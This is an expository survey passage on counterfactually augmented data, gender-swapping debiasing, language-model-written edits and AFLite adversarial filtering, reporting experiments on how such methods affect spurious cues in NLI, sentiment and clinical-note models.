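| Training pairs | Original | Revised premise | Revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

CAD raised scores by 20 points on pairs with a revised premise but by less than 4 on pairs with a revised hypothesis, where training on the full SNLI set gave better results than CAD. The gains differ because when editors rewrite only the premise, the same hypothesis appears in three pairs with three different labels, so the hypothesis alone doesn't predict the label in those pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44% after training on the same number of original and revised pairs combined.

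### A causal account

In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) asked why a model would use a word like "horror" and why counterfactual edits would stop it from doing so. In their simplest causal model, a hidden common cause z influences two features: x₁, which determines the label, and x₂, which does not. In a review, x₁ could be the expressions of opinion and x₂ the words about genre.

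x₁ = bz + u₁,  x₂ = cz + u₂,  y = kx₁ + u_y

The u terms are independent noise. A linear regression fitted to exact measurements of both features gives x₁ the weight k and x₂ no weight, even though x₂ is correlated with the label. If x₁ is measured with noise, x₂ also gets weight because it helps to estimate the true x₁. For example, suppose that b, c, k and the variances of z, u₁ and u₂ all equal 1, and that the measurement noise on x₁ has variance n. The weights are then 3/(3 + 2n) on x₁ and n/(3 + 2n) on x₂. With n = 1 they are 0.6 and 0.2, and with n = 3 both are one third.

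A written review has no measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of the text, learned from limited data, has a similar effect. An editor who changes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone removes the connection between x₂ and the label, so x₂ gets no weight however noisy x₁ is. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the case where the label is the writer's opinion and causes the words. A regression then uses both features even without measurement noise, and the editor's job is to write the review that the same person would have written if they held the opposite opinion.

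They tested this account by replacing words in the training data with random ones. If editors really mark the causal words, noise in those words should do the most harm on unfamiliar data, while noise in the other words should do little harm there or even help. The SVM results fit this prediction. Noise in the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 29 on Yelp, while noise in all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. The BERT results fit less well, because noise in the other words also lowered accuracy on Yelp, by 14 points, compared with 31 for noise in the edited words. Noise in words selected automatically, by a model's attention or gradients, did not produce the predicted pattern.

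### Complete and partial edits in a linear model

Both accounts so far assume that editors change everything that determines the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, worked out what happens when editors change only some of it. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all editors change the verb, a model can learn that only verbs affect the label.

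Their mathematical version is a linear model with Gaussian features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example x = [x_r, x_s] has robust features x_r, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features x_s, whose relation to the label may be different at test time. With unit variances, the features are distributed as

x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, I),  x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, I).

Least-squares regression with unlimited data finds the weights w that solve E[xxᵀ]w = E[xy]. Here E[xy] = μ and E[xxᵀ] = I + μμᵀ, where μ = [μ_r, μ_s], so w = μ/(1 + ‖μ‖²). The robust features get weights proportional to μ_r and the spurious features get weights proportional to μ_s, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the two kinds of feature.

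Now let an editor make a copy of every example with the label −y. The ideal edit moves the robust features by −2yμ_r, from the mean of the old class to the mean of the new one, and leaves x_s where it was. In the copies, x_s is therefore still centred on yμ_s although the label is now −y. Let y′ stand for the label of any example, original or copy. Over the whole training set,

E[x_s y′] = ½μ_s − ½μ_s = 0,
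E[x_r x_sᵀ] = ½μ_rμ_sᵀ − ½μ_rμ_sᵀ = 0.

The spurious features x_s are now uncorrelated with the label and with the robust features, so the regression gives them a weight of zero. The robust features keep their relation to the label, and the solution is w_inv = [μ_r/(1 + ‖μ_r‖²), 0]. This is the model a researcher would want, and obtaining it did not require anyone to specify x_s.

Suppose instead that the robust features consist of two groups, x₁ and x₂, and that editors change only x₁. The calculation for x_s then also applies to x₂. Because x₂ keeps its old values while the label flips, its correlation with the label cancels out and its weight falls to zero. The regression therefore gives a robust feature that editors never change the same zero weight as a spurious one. The solution is w_inc = [μ₁/(1 + ‖μ₁‖²), 0, 0].

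Partial editing therefore removes the spurious features and some of the robust ones. Whether this is better than no editing depends on how much of the robust signal the editors cover. To compare the two, let ‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1 and let a = ‖μ₁‖² be the edited share of the robust signal. Joshi and He define a model's error as the mean squared difference between its predictions and those of w_inv on test data where x_s is pure noise with unit variance.

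Without edits, the weights are μ/3, while w_inv equals μ_r/2 on the robust features. The two predictions differ by μ_rᵀx_r/6 − μ_sᵀx_s/3. Since E[(μ_rᵀx_r)²] = 2 and E[(μ_sᵀx_s)²] = 1, the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

With partial edits, write S = μ₁ᵀx₁ and T = μ₂ᵀx₂. The predictions differ by (S + T)/2 − S/(1 + a). The averages needed are E[S²] = a(1 + a), E[T²] = (1 − a)(2 − a) and E[ST] = a(1 − a), and the error simplifies to

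(1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

| Edited share a | Error with partial edits | Error without edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 |

Partial edits are thus worse than none when they cover less than half of the robust signal, and better when they cover more. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, (1 + √13)/6 or about 0.767, because the proof in their appendix treats x₁ and x₂ as uncorrelated on the test data and so leaves out E[ST]. The two groups are independent given the label, but they are correlated overall because both depend on it. Including the missing term lowers the error, which would otherwise be 0.45 at a = 0.25. The correction lowers the threshold, but their qualitative conclusion still holds.

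The model may also explain why CAD worked better for sentiment than for NLI. To reverse a review, an editor has to change nearly every expression of opinion in it. When Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited words from the original training reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 49% on the original test set, so the remaining text carried little usable sentiment. In NLI, changing one word is often enough, and the editor leaves alone all the other words that could have changed the label. The edited share is therefore probably high for reviews and low for sentence pairs, though nobody has measured it for real text.

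### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

If the linear model is a good guide, a model trained on one kind of edit should do badly on the others. Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs into types with linguistic rules and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the baseline was trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives accuracy by type of edit in the test set, averaged over five runs.

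| Training data | Word replaced | Insertion | Phrase replaced | Quantifier | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertion | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved performance on the same type of edit and mostly reduced it on the others. The largest loss was on negation, where the model trained on insertions scored 55.0%, compared with 69.3% without augmentation. That model did improve on deletions, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with several others, and training on it did little harm to performance on any type of edit.

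The size of the loss on negation is uncertain because that test set has only 80 examples. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of the training data, the gap was 9 points instead of 14. The gap disappeared with a larger training set of 7,000 pairs, 10% of them edited, where the baseline and the model trained on insertions both scored 77.3% on negation. This roughly matches the linear model, in which an unedited feature keeps a fraction 1 − 2p of its correlation with the label when edited copies are a share p of the training data. That fraction is zero when p is one half and 80% when p is one tenth.

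Training on word replacements also transferred better than training on negations in BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. A model trained on 9,427 questions, 683 of them with replaced words, beat the unaugmented baseline on all five types of edit in the test, including insertions (66.8% against 57.1%). A model trained in the same way on negations did slightly worse than the baseline on word and phrase replacements.

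Joshi and He then varied the number of edit types while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. They started with insertions, added one type at a time and tested each model on MNLI. Accuracy rose as the edits became more varied, and with all types it was higher than with ordinary SNLI data. This is fairly direct evidence that the variety of edits affects accuracy independently of the size of the training set.

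More data from the same editors did not help as much. CAD was better than an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary data did better, presumably because new pairs kept adding new ways for a label to depend on a sentence, while new edits mostly repeated old ones. On BoolQ, more CAD reduced accuracy on questions from another dataset.

CAD also helped less when the model was better pretrained. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% after training on CAD and 59.7% after training on ordinary SNLI data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% with the ordinary data. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa can already learn rare but useful patterns from ordinary examples, so the narrower range of CAD hurts it more than the edits help. This fits the finding that models with more pretraining need fewer counterexamples.

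### How the edits strengthened negation and overlap cues

Editors who look for the smallest change that flips a label tend to repeat the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI. One of these habits is negation. When Kaushik and colleagues' editors turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradictory one, "no" was among the words they inserted most often. Joshi and He found that contradiction was the most common label among original pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, and that its share among such pairs was even higher in the CAD.

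Models trained on CAD relied more on negation than models trained on ordinary SNLI data. On the negation challenge set from the inoculation experiments, accuracy was 49.6% with CAD and 57.5% with SNLI data. On natural MNLI pairs that are not contradictions but have a negation in the hypothesis, accuracy was 55.7% with CAD and 63.3% with SNLI data.

The two halves of the data explain how CAD could strengthen the link between negation and contradiction and still make hypothesis-only classifiers much worse. Where editors rewrote the premise, each hypothesis occurs with all three labels, so nothing in the hypothesis alone, including negation, predicts the label. The stronger link must therefore come from the other half, where editors wrote new hypotheses and their habits could again become cues. Those hypotheses do contain some of the same cues as SNLI, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained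 on all of SNLI still scored 53% on them, compared with 35% for guessing.

Among pairs with high word overlap, where more than 90% of the words in the hypothesis appear in the premise, the share labelled "entailment" was also higher in CAD than in the original pairs. Deletion is again the likely cause. For instance, one editor turned a neutral hypothesis about a woman washing dishes in a river into an entailed one by dropping "while camping". It is unknown whether this made models rely more on word overlap. They scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS both with and without CAD, so their scores had little room to fall.

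These findings show that a general instruction to avoid unnecessary changes does not protect against a cue that editors find useful. They do not establish full cue substitution, because the experiments did not measure whether one cue fell and another rose within the same trained model.

### The same money spent on ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. On MNLI, the models trained with the revised pairs did better than those trained on only the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

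On most of the special test sets, CAD and ordinary data also gave similar results. The exception was the same negation challenge set, where models trained on CAD did worse than those trained on ordinary data, and even worse than those trained on just the 1,700 originals without the 6,600 edited pairs. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had amplified the link between negation and contradiction, and Joshi and He later confirmed this with their counts.

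They also found that the CAD was less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with about 60,200 in ordinary SNLI samples of the same size. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because an edited example repeats most of the words of its original.

If an edit and a new example improve a model about equally, the case for CAD depends on which is cheaper. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, argued that edits are cheaper. Their workers changed up to four words in BoolQ questions to flip the answer, and produced a dataset of 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals. If an edit costs r times as much as a new question, an original with three edits costs 1 + 3r times as much as a new question. A budget for 1,500 new questions therefore buys 1,500 questions in such groups of four when r = 1, and 3,000 when r = 1/3.

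In their experiments with RoBERTa, edits were better value than new questions when r, the cost of an edit divided by the cost of a new question, was 0.6 or less. When the two cost the same, the number of edits per original made no difference on two of three test sets, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for NLI. They estimated the actual ratio at about one third, and expected this to give gains of about 10% on questions edited by experts and 5% on questions from another dataset. This estimate is less certain than the rest of their argument because, although they knew their edited questions cost $0.20 each, they did not know what the original BoolQ questions had cost and assumed a typical price of $0.60.

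Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured annotation time for NLI directly and found that editing saved none. Their annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, either from scratch or by editing existing text. Both took three to four minutes per premise. The comparison with counterfactual editing is not exact, since the annotators were professionals and were not editing labelled examples. But Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about four minutes for a single revised sentence, which also gives little reason to think that editing is quick in NLI. Annotators may spend much of their time thinking of a sentence that fits the label, and pre-filled text only saves typing. Khashabi and colleagues' lower price could still be realistic for short questions with two possible answers.

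In Bowman and colleagues' data, when annotators edited copies of the premise into all three hypotheses, the strong link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared, and a hypothesis-only model's accuracy fell from 58% to 40%. Editing can therefore weaken the negation cue that it strengthened in CAD, perhaps because all three hypotheses here started from the same sentence. Although this data had fewer artifacts, RoBERTa models that first trained on it did worse on a collection of other language tasks, with an average score of 69.6 compared with 72.2 for hypotheses written from scratch.

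### More varied edits

Researchers who still favour CAD attribute these failures to repetitive edits and consider the idea of editing sound. Joshi and He's own experiment with more edit types supports them, as do results from tasks where the label depends on many parts of a text. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa to detect sexism and hate speech, using equal amounts of data with and without human-written edits. The edits lowered accuracy on data like the training set but raised it on nearly all test sets from other sources.

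The instruction to edit as little as possible may be part of the problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that looser rewrites of film reviews helped sentiment models more than minimal edits did, as long as the new review stayed fairly similar to the original. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) compared human-written CAD with machine-written edits that drew on sentences retrieved from other reviews. The machine-written edits were more varied, and fewer individual words in them were strongly correlated with a label. Although about 41% of them had the wrong label, they led to higher accuracy on reviews and posts from other sources (for example, 90.8% against 88.2% on one set of film review sentences). The human edits remained better on test reviews that people had edited in the same way. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that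 machine-written edits had mixed effects on accuracy and robustness for a multilingual BERT.

Human editors can also produce more variety when they are shown retrieved sentences as inspiration. Dixit and colleagues asked crowdworkers to edit 200 MNLI examples with or without such sentences on the screen, and those who saw them made larger and more varied changes. The experiment measured only the edits, so it is uncertain whether a large NLI dataset collected this way would work better than the same number of ordinary examples.

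## Counterfactual edits that change only the shortcut

Label-preserving edits change the cue but not the correct answer, so a model trained on both the original and edited examples can learn to ignore the cue. Much of the early work on this method aimed to reduce gender stereotypes, often in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing.

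### Too much sensitivity and too little

| Version | Sentence | Does the pronoun refer to the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The doctor ran because he was late. | Yes |
| Label-preserving edit | The doctor ran because she was late. | Yes |
| Label-flipping edit | The doctor ran because it was late. | No |

A model that associates doctors with men may connect "doctor" with "he" but not with "she". It is too sensitive to the pronoun's gender, and the label-preserving edit trains it to give the same answer for both pronouns. Another model might connect every pronoun to the nearest noun, and the label-flipping edit addresses this insensitivity to meaning.

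A label-preserving edit, unlike a label-flipping one, requires the editor to know the cue and be able to change it without affecting the answer.

Joshi and He's linear model extends to label-preserving edits. Each edit shifts the spurious features x_s by −2yμ_s and leaves the label and the robust features x_r unchanged. x_s is then uncorrelated with the label and with x_r across the originals and edited copies combined, so the regression reaches the ideal solution w_inv.

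Label-preserving edits that miss some cues leave the model using those cues, whereas incomplete label-flipping edits can remove the weight on robust features. Suppose ‖μ_r‖² = 1 and two cues have means μ₁ and μ₂, each with a squared norm of ½. If the editor changes only the first cue, its weight falls to zero, but the weight on the second rises from μ₂/3 to 2μ₂/5. The weight on the robust features rises in the same proportion.

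### Swapping gendered words

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu et al., 2018) introduced the term counterfactual data augmentation for label-preserving edits. For a dataset D and an edit c, the model trains on D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}. The paper's edit swaps the words in pairs such as he/she and actor/actress. A more careful version uses grammar to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his", and leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person, as "Queen" does in "Queen Elizabeth".

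They measured bias as the difference between a model's scores for two matched sentences, like the first two in the table above. Augmentation reduced the average difference across occupations from 3.00 to 1.03 in one coreference model and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another, and accuracy hardly changed in either. When they also removed gender from the second model's word representations after training, the model overcorrected and favoured women by 2.03 on average.

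These test sentences came from templates, so the results show that the debiasing transfers to new wordings. But gender was swapped in the test sentences using the same kind of word list as in the training edits, so the results could not show whether the debiasing extended to other signs of gender, such as first names.

Names also cause a problem during training. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a text about Tom that says "He is a successful and powerful executive". The careful version of gender swapping leaves "he" unchanged in the copy because it refers to a named person. The augmented data then contains "he" with "executive" twice, which may strengthen the stereotype. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), which independently proposed gender swapping, avoids this by anonymising names first.

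Hall Maudslay and colleagues paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching them by frequency and by how strongly each is associated with one gender. They also made the swaps in each document with a probability of one half, rather than adding a swapped copy, because duplication makes nearly all word counts even, which is unnatural.

They tested these changes on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words by the contexts they occur in. In embeddings trained on news text, plain swapping reduced the association of maths and art with male and female words from 1.32 to 0.67 standard deviations. The reduction did not carry over to male and female first names, whose association with career and family was 1.74 before and 1.79 after. Swapping the names as well and substituting documents reduced this only to 1.45.

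Swapping can also happen at test time, as in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), which averages the representations of a sentence and its swapped copy.

### Languages with grammatical gender

In many languages, changing the gender of a noun means changing other words too. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled). The feminine version, "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta", changes four of the six words.

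Their method has four steps:

1. A parser identifies the grammatical relations between the words, along with each word's base form, gender and number.
2. A program changes the gender of a noun that refers to a person.
3. A probabilistic model infers which other words have to change.
4. Another model produces the new word forms.

The third step uses a Markov random field, which scores combinations of grammatical tags m for a sentence with parse tree T and parts of speech p:

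Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φ_i(m_i) · ψ(m_i, m_j | p_i, p_j, ℓ)

The product covers all pairs of words i and j joined by a grammatical relation ℓ. The factor ψ is high when their tags agree, and φ_i favours leaving a tag unchanged, which keeps the edit small. The method produced the correct form for 90% of the words in Spanish test sentences and 87% in Hebrew ones. It was less reliable on phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), where it could change one noun but not the other.

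Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models in four languages and compared the log-probabilities of matched masculine and feminine phrases. On average, their edits reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

Plain word swapping taught the Spanish model bad grammar. Before augmentation, the model assigned a log-probability of −27.6 to "El ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer) and −32.2 to the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno". After plain swapping, the ungrammatical phrase was more probable, at −27.1 compared with −27.8 for the correct one. With the four-step method, the correct phrase was again more probable, at −28.5 compared with −33.5.

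### Gender information that debiasing leaves behind

A model may pass a test for the edited words while other words still carry the same information. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for two methods that debias word embeddings without editing any text. Both methods define a word's bias by its position along a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", and make gender-neutral words such as "nurse" neutral along that direction.

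Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that were most biased before debiasing. They trained a classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of these words to predict whether each had been associated with men or women, and tested it on the rest. It was right for 88.9% of the words with one debiasing method and 96.5% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

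Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran similar tests on word swapping and found that plain swapping did not remove these indirect associations either. Swapping names as well reduced gender clustering among biased words by 49% on average, but a classifier could still recover the gender association of 88.9% of the words in embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

These results don't show that a model trained on such embeddings would use the remaining information, and not all of that information is necessarily undesirable. For example, "engineer" and "car" are both stereotypically male, but they are also related in ways that have little to do with gender.

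### Clinical notes in another caregiver's style

A short word list can cover many of the explicit references to gender in a text, but it can't capture a person's writing style. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict patients' conditions from hospital notes. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis in one hospital but mislead the model in another.

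The ideal training set would contain every patient's note as each of the K caregivers would have written it, always with the same diagnosis. The model would then minimise the average loss over N patients and K versions:

(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂_i(c)), y_i)

Here x̂_i(c) is an estimate of the note that caregiver c would have written about patient i. The method depends on several causal assumptions:

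- **A stable medical signal.** Each note contains all the relevant information about the condition in a form that a model can separate from style. Only the link between caregiver and condition changes between hospitals.
- **No hidden confounding.** Among patients with the same auxiliary data M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to what each caregiver would have written. In symbols, X(c) ⊥ C | M.
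- **A constant effect.** For patients with the same M, a given caregiver changes the representation of an earlier note by the same amount: x_i(c) = x_i,pre + ρ(c, m_i). Only the clinical experiments need this assumption.

The auxiliary data helps separate style from content. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitates this caregiver from the notes alone may invent blood pressure readings for other patients.

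#### Why augmentation can need fewer examples than reweighting

Reweighting, the main alternative, gives each example the weight w = P(y)P(c)/P(y, c), which makes condition and caregiver independent in the weighted data. It requires no counterfactual notes, but it relies heavily on rare combinations of condition and caregiver.

Suppose 1,000 notes cover two equally common conditions, and one caregiver sees 95% of the patients with the first condition while another sees 95% of the patients with the second. The 950 typical notes each get a weight of about 0.53 and the 50 exceptions each get a weight of 10, so the exceptions make up half of the total weight.

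Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on how far the true error can exceed the training error, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

Reweighting: √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/N) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/N
Augmentation: √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

In the reweighting bound, d₂ is the average squared weight and d_∞ is the largest weight. The paper's formula inverts the ratio, apparently by mistake. In the example, d₂ is about 5.3, so reweighting would need roughly five times as many notes for similar precision. This is only a guide because it compares upper bounds.

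D is the average distance between the distributions of generated and true counterfactual notes, and λ is another error term that disappears when the edits are accurate. Neither shrinks as N grows, so reweighting can outperform augmentation with enough data. In a simulation where edits moved the spurious features only about 20% of the way to their target, augmentation was better with small samples, but reweighting overtook it as the sample grew.

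#### Results in other hospitals

The clinical experiments used MIMIC-III, a collection of over 2 million notes from one Boston medical centre. For each patient, Feder and colleagues looked for a similar patient who had started with the same caregiver but whose discharge summary someone else wrote. They took the difference between the vectors for the second patient's earlier note and discharge summary, and added it to the vector for the first patient's earlier note. The results are vectors, so nobody can read them to check whether the medical content is still correct.

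A model trained with these edits identified medical conditions in notes from other institutions with over 7 percentage points higher precision and over 8 points higher recall than a model trained the ordinary way. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for the separate task of finding private demographic details in notes.

| Training method | MIMIC-III | Other institution |
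|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Extra examples from a language model, without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Counterfactual notes | 79.7 | 71.9 |

This result shows transfer to naturally different data, though the advantage over reweighting is only about 2 points on this task. Extra examples without matching gave the best score on MIMIC-III and the worst elsewhere, so the gain did not come just from having more data. But the experiments did not measure how much each model relied on style, and hospitals differ in more than style.

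Feder and colleagues also edited readable text. They selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews, giving it matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food. Accuracy on reviews without this correlation rose from 64% to 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting.

### Language models as editors

Researchers now use language models to write both kinds of edit for classifiers and to edit chatbot replies for training reward models. Many systems for classifiers flip the label while keeping a cue in place. Dixit and colleagues base their edits on retrieved text, while *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) first breaks a text into simple statements. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) targets two-word phrases that predict an NLI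 label.

| Work | How the system edits | Validity check | Cues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | A retriever trained on human edits finds text that suggests a different label. GPT-3 rewrites the example using keywords from it. | No filter. A manual check of 100 examples found about 40% wrong labels. | Word overlap (HANS), among other challenge sets |
| Jin and colleagues | Several classifiers vote on which words determine the label. A language model splits the text into subject–predicate–object triples, changes those with the chosen words, keeps those with cue words, and writes a new text. The system also swaps gendered words. | No thorough check of the triples or the new texts | Cue words and gender |
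| Román Jaimes | GPT-5 mini makes a small change to the premise to flip the label, and keeps the hypothesis. | Two language models must both approve each edit, with manual checks of the validation set. | Phrases in the hypothesis |

Dixit and colleagues added 9,500 edits to MNLI and trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Its HANS score rose from 68.2% to 72.6%. When the edits instead came from GPT-3 without retrieved text, the score was only 64.4%. Those edits contained about twice as many negations as the first set, so GPT-3 alone tended to add negations much as human editors do. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult NLI examples, scores rose slightly on two parts and fell on the third.

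Jin and colleagues report larger gains, but these are harder to interpret. Their BERT model, trained on IMDb reviews, scored 52.3% on human-edited reviews without augmentation and 87.2% with it. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored 82% on human-edited reviews after training on just 1,700 original reviews, so much of the gain from augmentation may come from an unusually weak baseline.

On two other review datasets, Jin and colleagues report that the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model's scores separate two classes, rose from 63.2 to 83.2 and from 61.2 to 74.0. Ordinary language-model augmentation that ignored cues reached 83.0 and 71.6, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting cues. In separate tests of gender bias, where 50 is ideal, additional pretraining on IMDb and the new texts moved BERT's score from 57.8 to 51.4 on one benchmark and from 59.0 to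 52.0 on another. These results cover two kinds of cue but do not show whether repairing one changed reliance on the other.

Román Jaimes chose the target phrases with the score log count(w, l) × log(P(l|w)/P(l)), which is high for phrases that are fairly common and strongly tied to a label. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions. The training set combined 14,631 edited pairs, their originals, and an equal number of SNLI pairs drawn at random for each pass through the data.

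This balanced sampling prevented most of the loss on ordinary examples. A small model called ELECTRA scored 89.4% on SNLI before the repair, 84.1% after training on only the edited pairs and their originals, and 88.4% with balanced sampling. It got both the original and the edited version right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. But the same system wrote the training and test edits, and the model wasn't tested on outside data, so any out-of-distribution gain is unknown.

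### How an edit becomes a new cue

A fluent edit can still remove information that determines the label. To illustrate their method, Feder and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a discharge summary and then rewrite it in another doctor's style. The original mentions the patient's history of hypertension, but the shorter rewrite omits it. If hypertension were one of the conditions to identify, the rewrite would have the wrong label, and training on many such rewrites could teach a model to link a detailed style with hypertension.

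Even edits with correct labels can leave a trace of how they were made. In Román Jaimes's data, the edits turn entailed pairs into contradictions, contradictions into entailed pairs, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so no edited pair is neutral. A model that could recognise GPT-5 mini's writing could therefore follow the old cue for human-written premises and reverse it for machine-written ones. For example, it could answer "contradiction" when "nobody is" follows an original premise and "entailment" when it follows an edited one. This would also work on the test set, because GPT-5 mini wrote the edits there too.

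Nobody has shown that ELECTRA uses a language model's style to tell whether the answer has flipped, but BERT could often tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals. One remedy would be to have the same language model also rewrite premises without changing the label, so that its style no longer signals a flip. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains on both kinds of edit but uses a language model only for the label-flipping ones, which could leave a similar trace.

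## Adversarial filtering of easy examples

Adversarial filtering removes training examples whose labels a simple classifier can reliably guess, because these examples may contain shortcuts. A model trained without them is less likely to learn those shortcuts, and nobody has to identify the shortcuts beforehand. Filtering also adds no new text, whereas the writers of counterexamples and edits can introduce new cues. However, it can also remove examples that are easy because their answers are obvious to anyone who understands them.

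### How AFLite selects examples

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to build a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then gave it a theoretical basis and applied it to existing datasets. For SNLI, it works as follows:

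1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a vector, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into 50,000 for training and the rest for testing. Train a linear classifier on the training vectors and have it predict the labels of the others. Do this for 64 random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its test predictions that were correct.
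4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to 10,000 at a time, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples. Stop after a round in which fewer than 10,000 examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

For example, a pair that lands in the test part 58 times and is classified correctly 50 times scores 0.86, so it is a candidate for removal. Repeating the process matters because deletions can create new cues.

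In theory, the goal is to find the subset S, above some minimum size, on which classifiers that see only the fixed vectors have the lowest expected test accuracy. Comparing all possible subsets is not feasible. But this expected accuracy is the average of the predictability scores p(i),

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i),

so removing the highest-scoring examples is a reasonable approximation. It is not exact, because each removal changes the scores of the examples that remain.

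Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which features were shortcuts. The points of two classes lay in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, but extra features revealed the class of 75% of the points. In the version with the widest gap between the classes, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that could learn the circles fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter removed most of the shortcut and left the task intact because the shortcut was linear and the task was not. RoBERTa's vectors for sentence pairs, however, may represent meaning as well as cues, and a linear classifier can use both.

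### Results on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues used filtered SNLI both as a harder benchmark and to train models for other tests. For the benchmark, they filtered the training and test examples the same way.

| Accuracy (%) | Full SNLI, 550,000 training pairs | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

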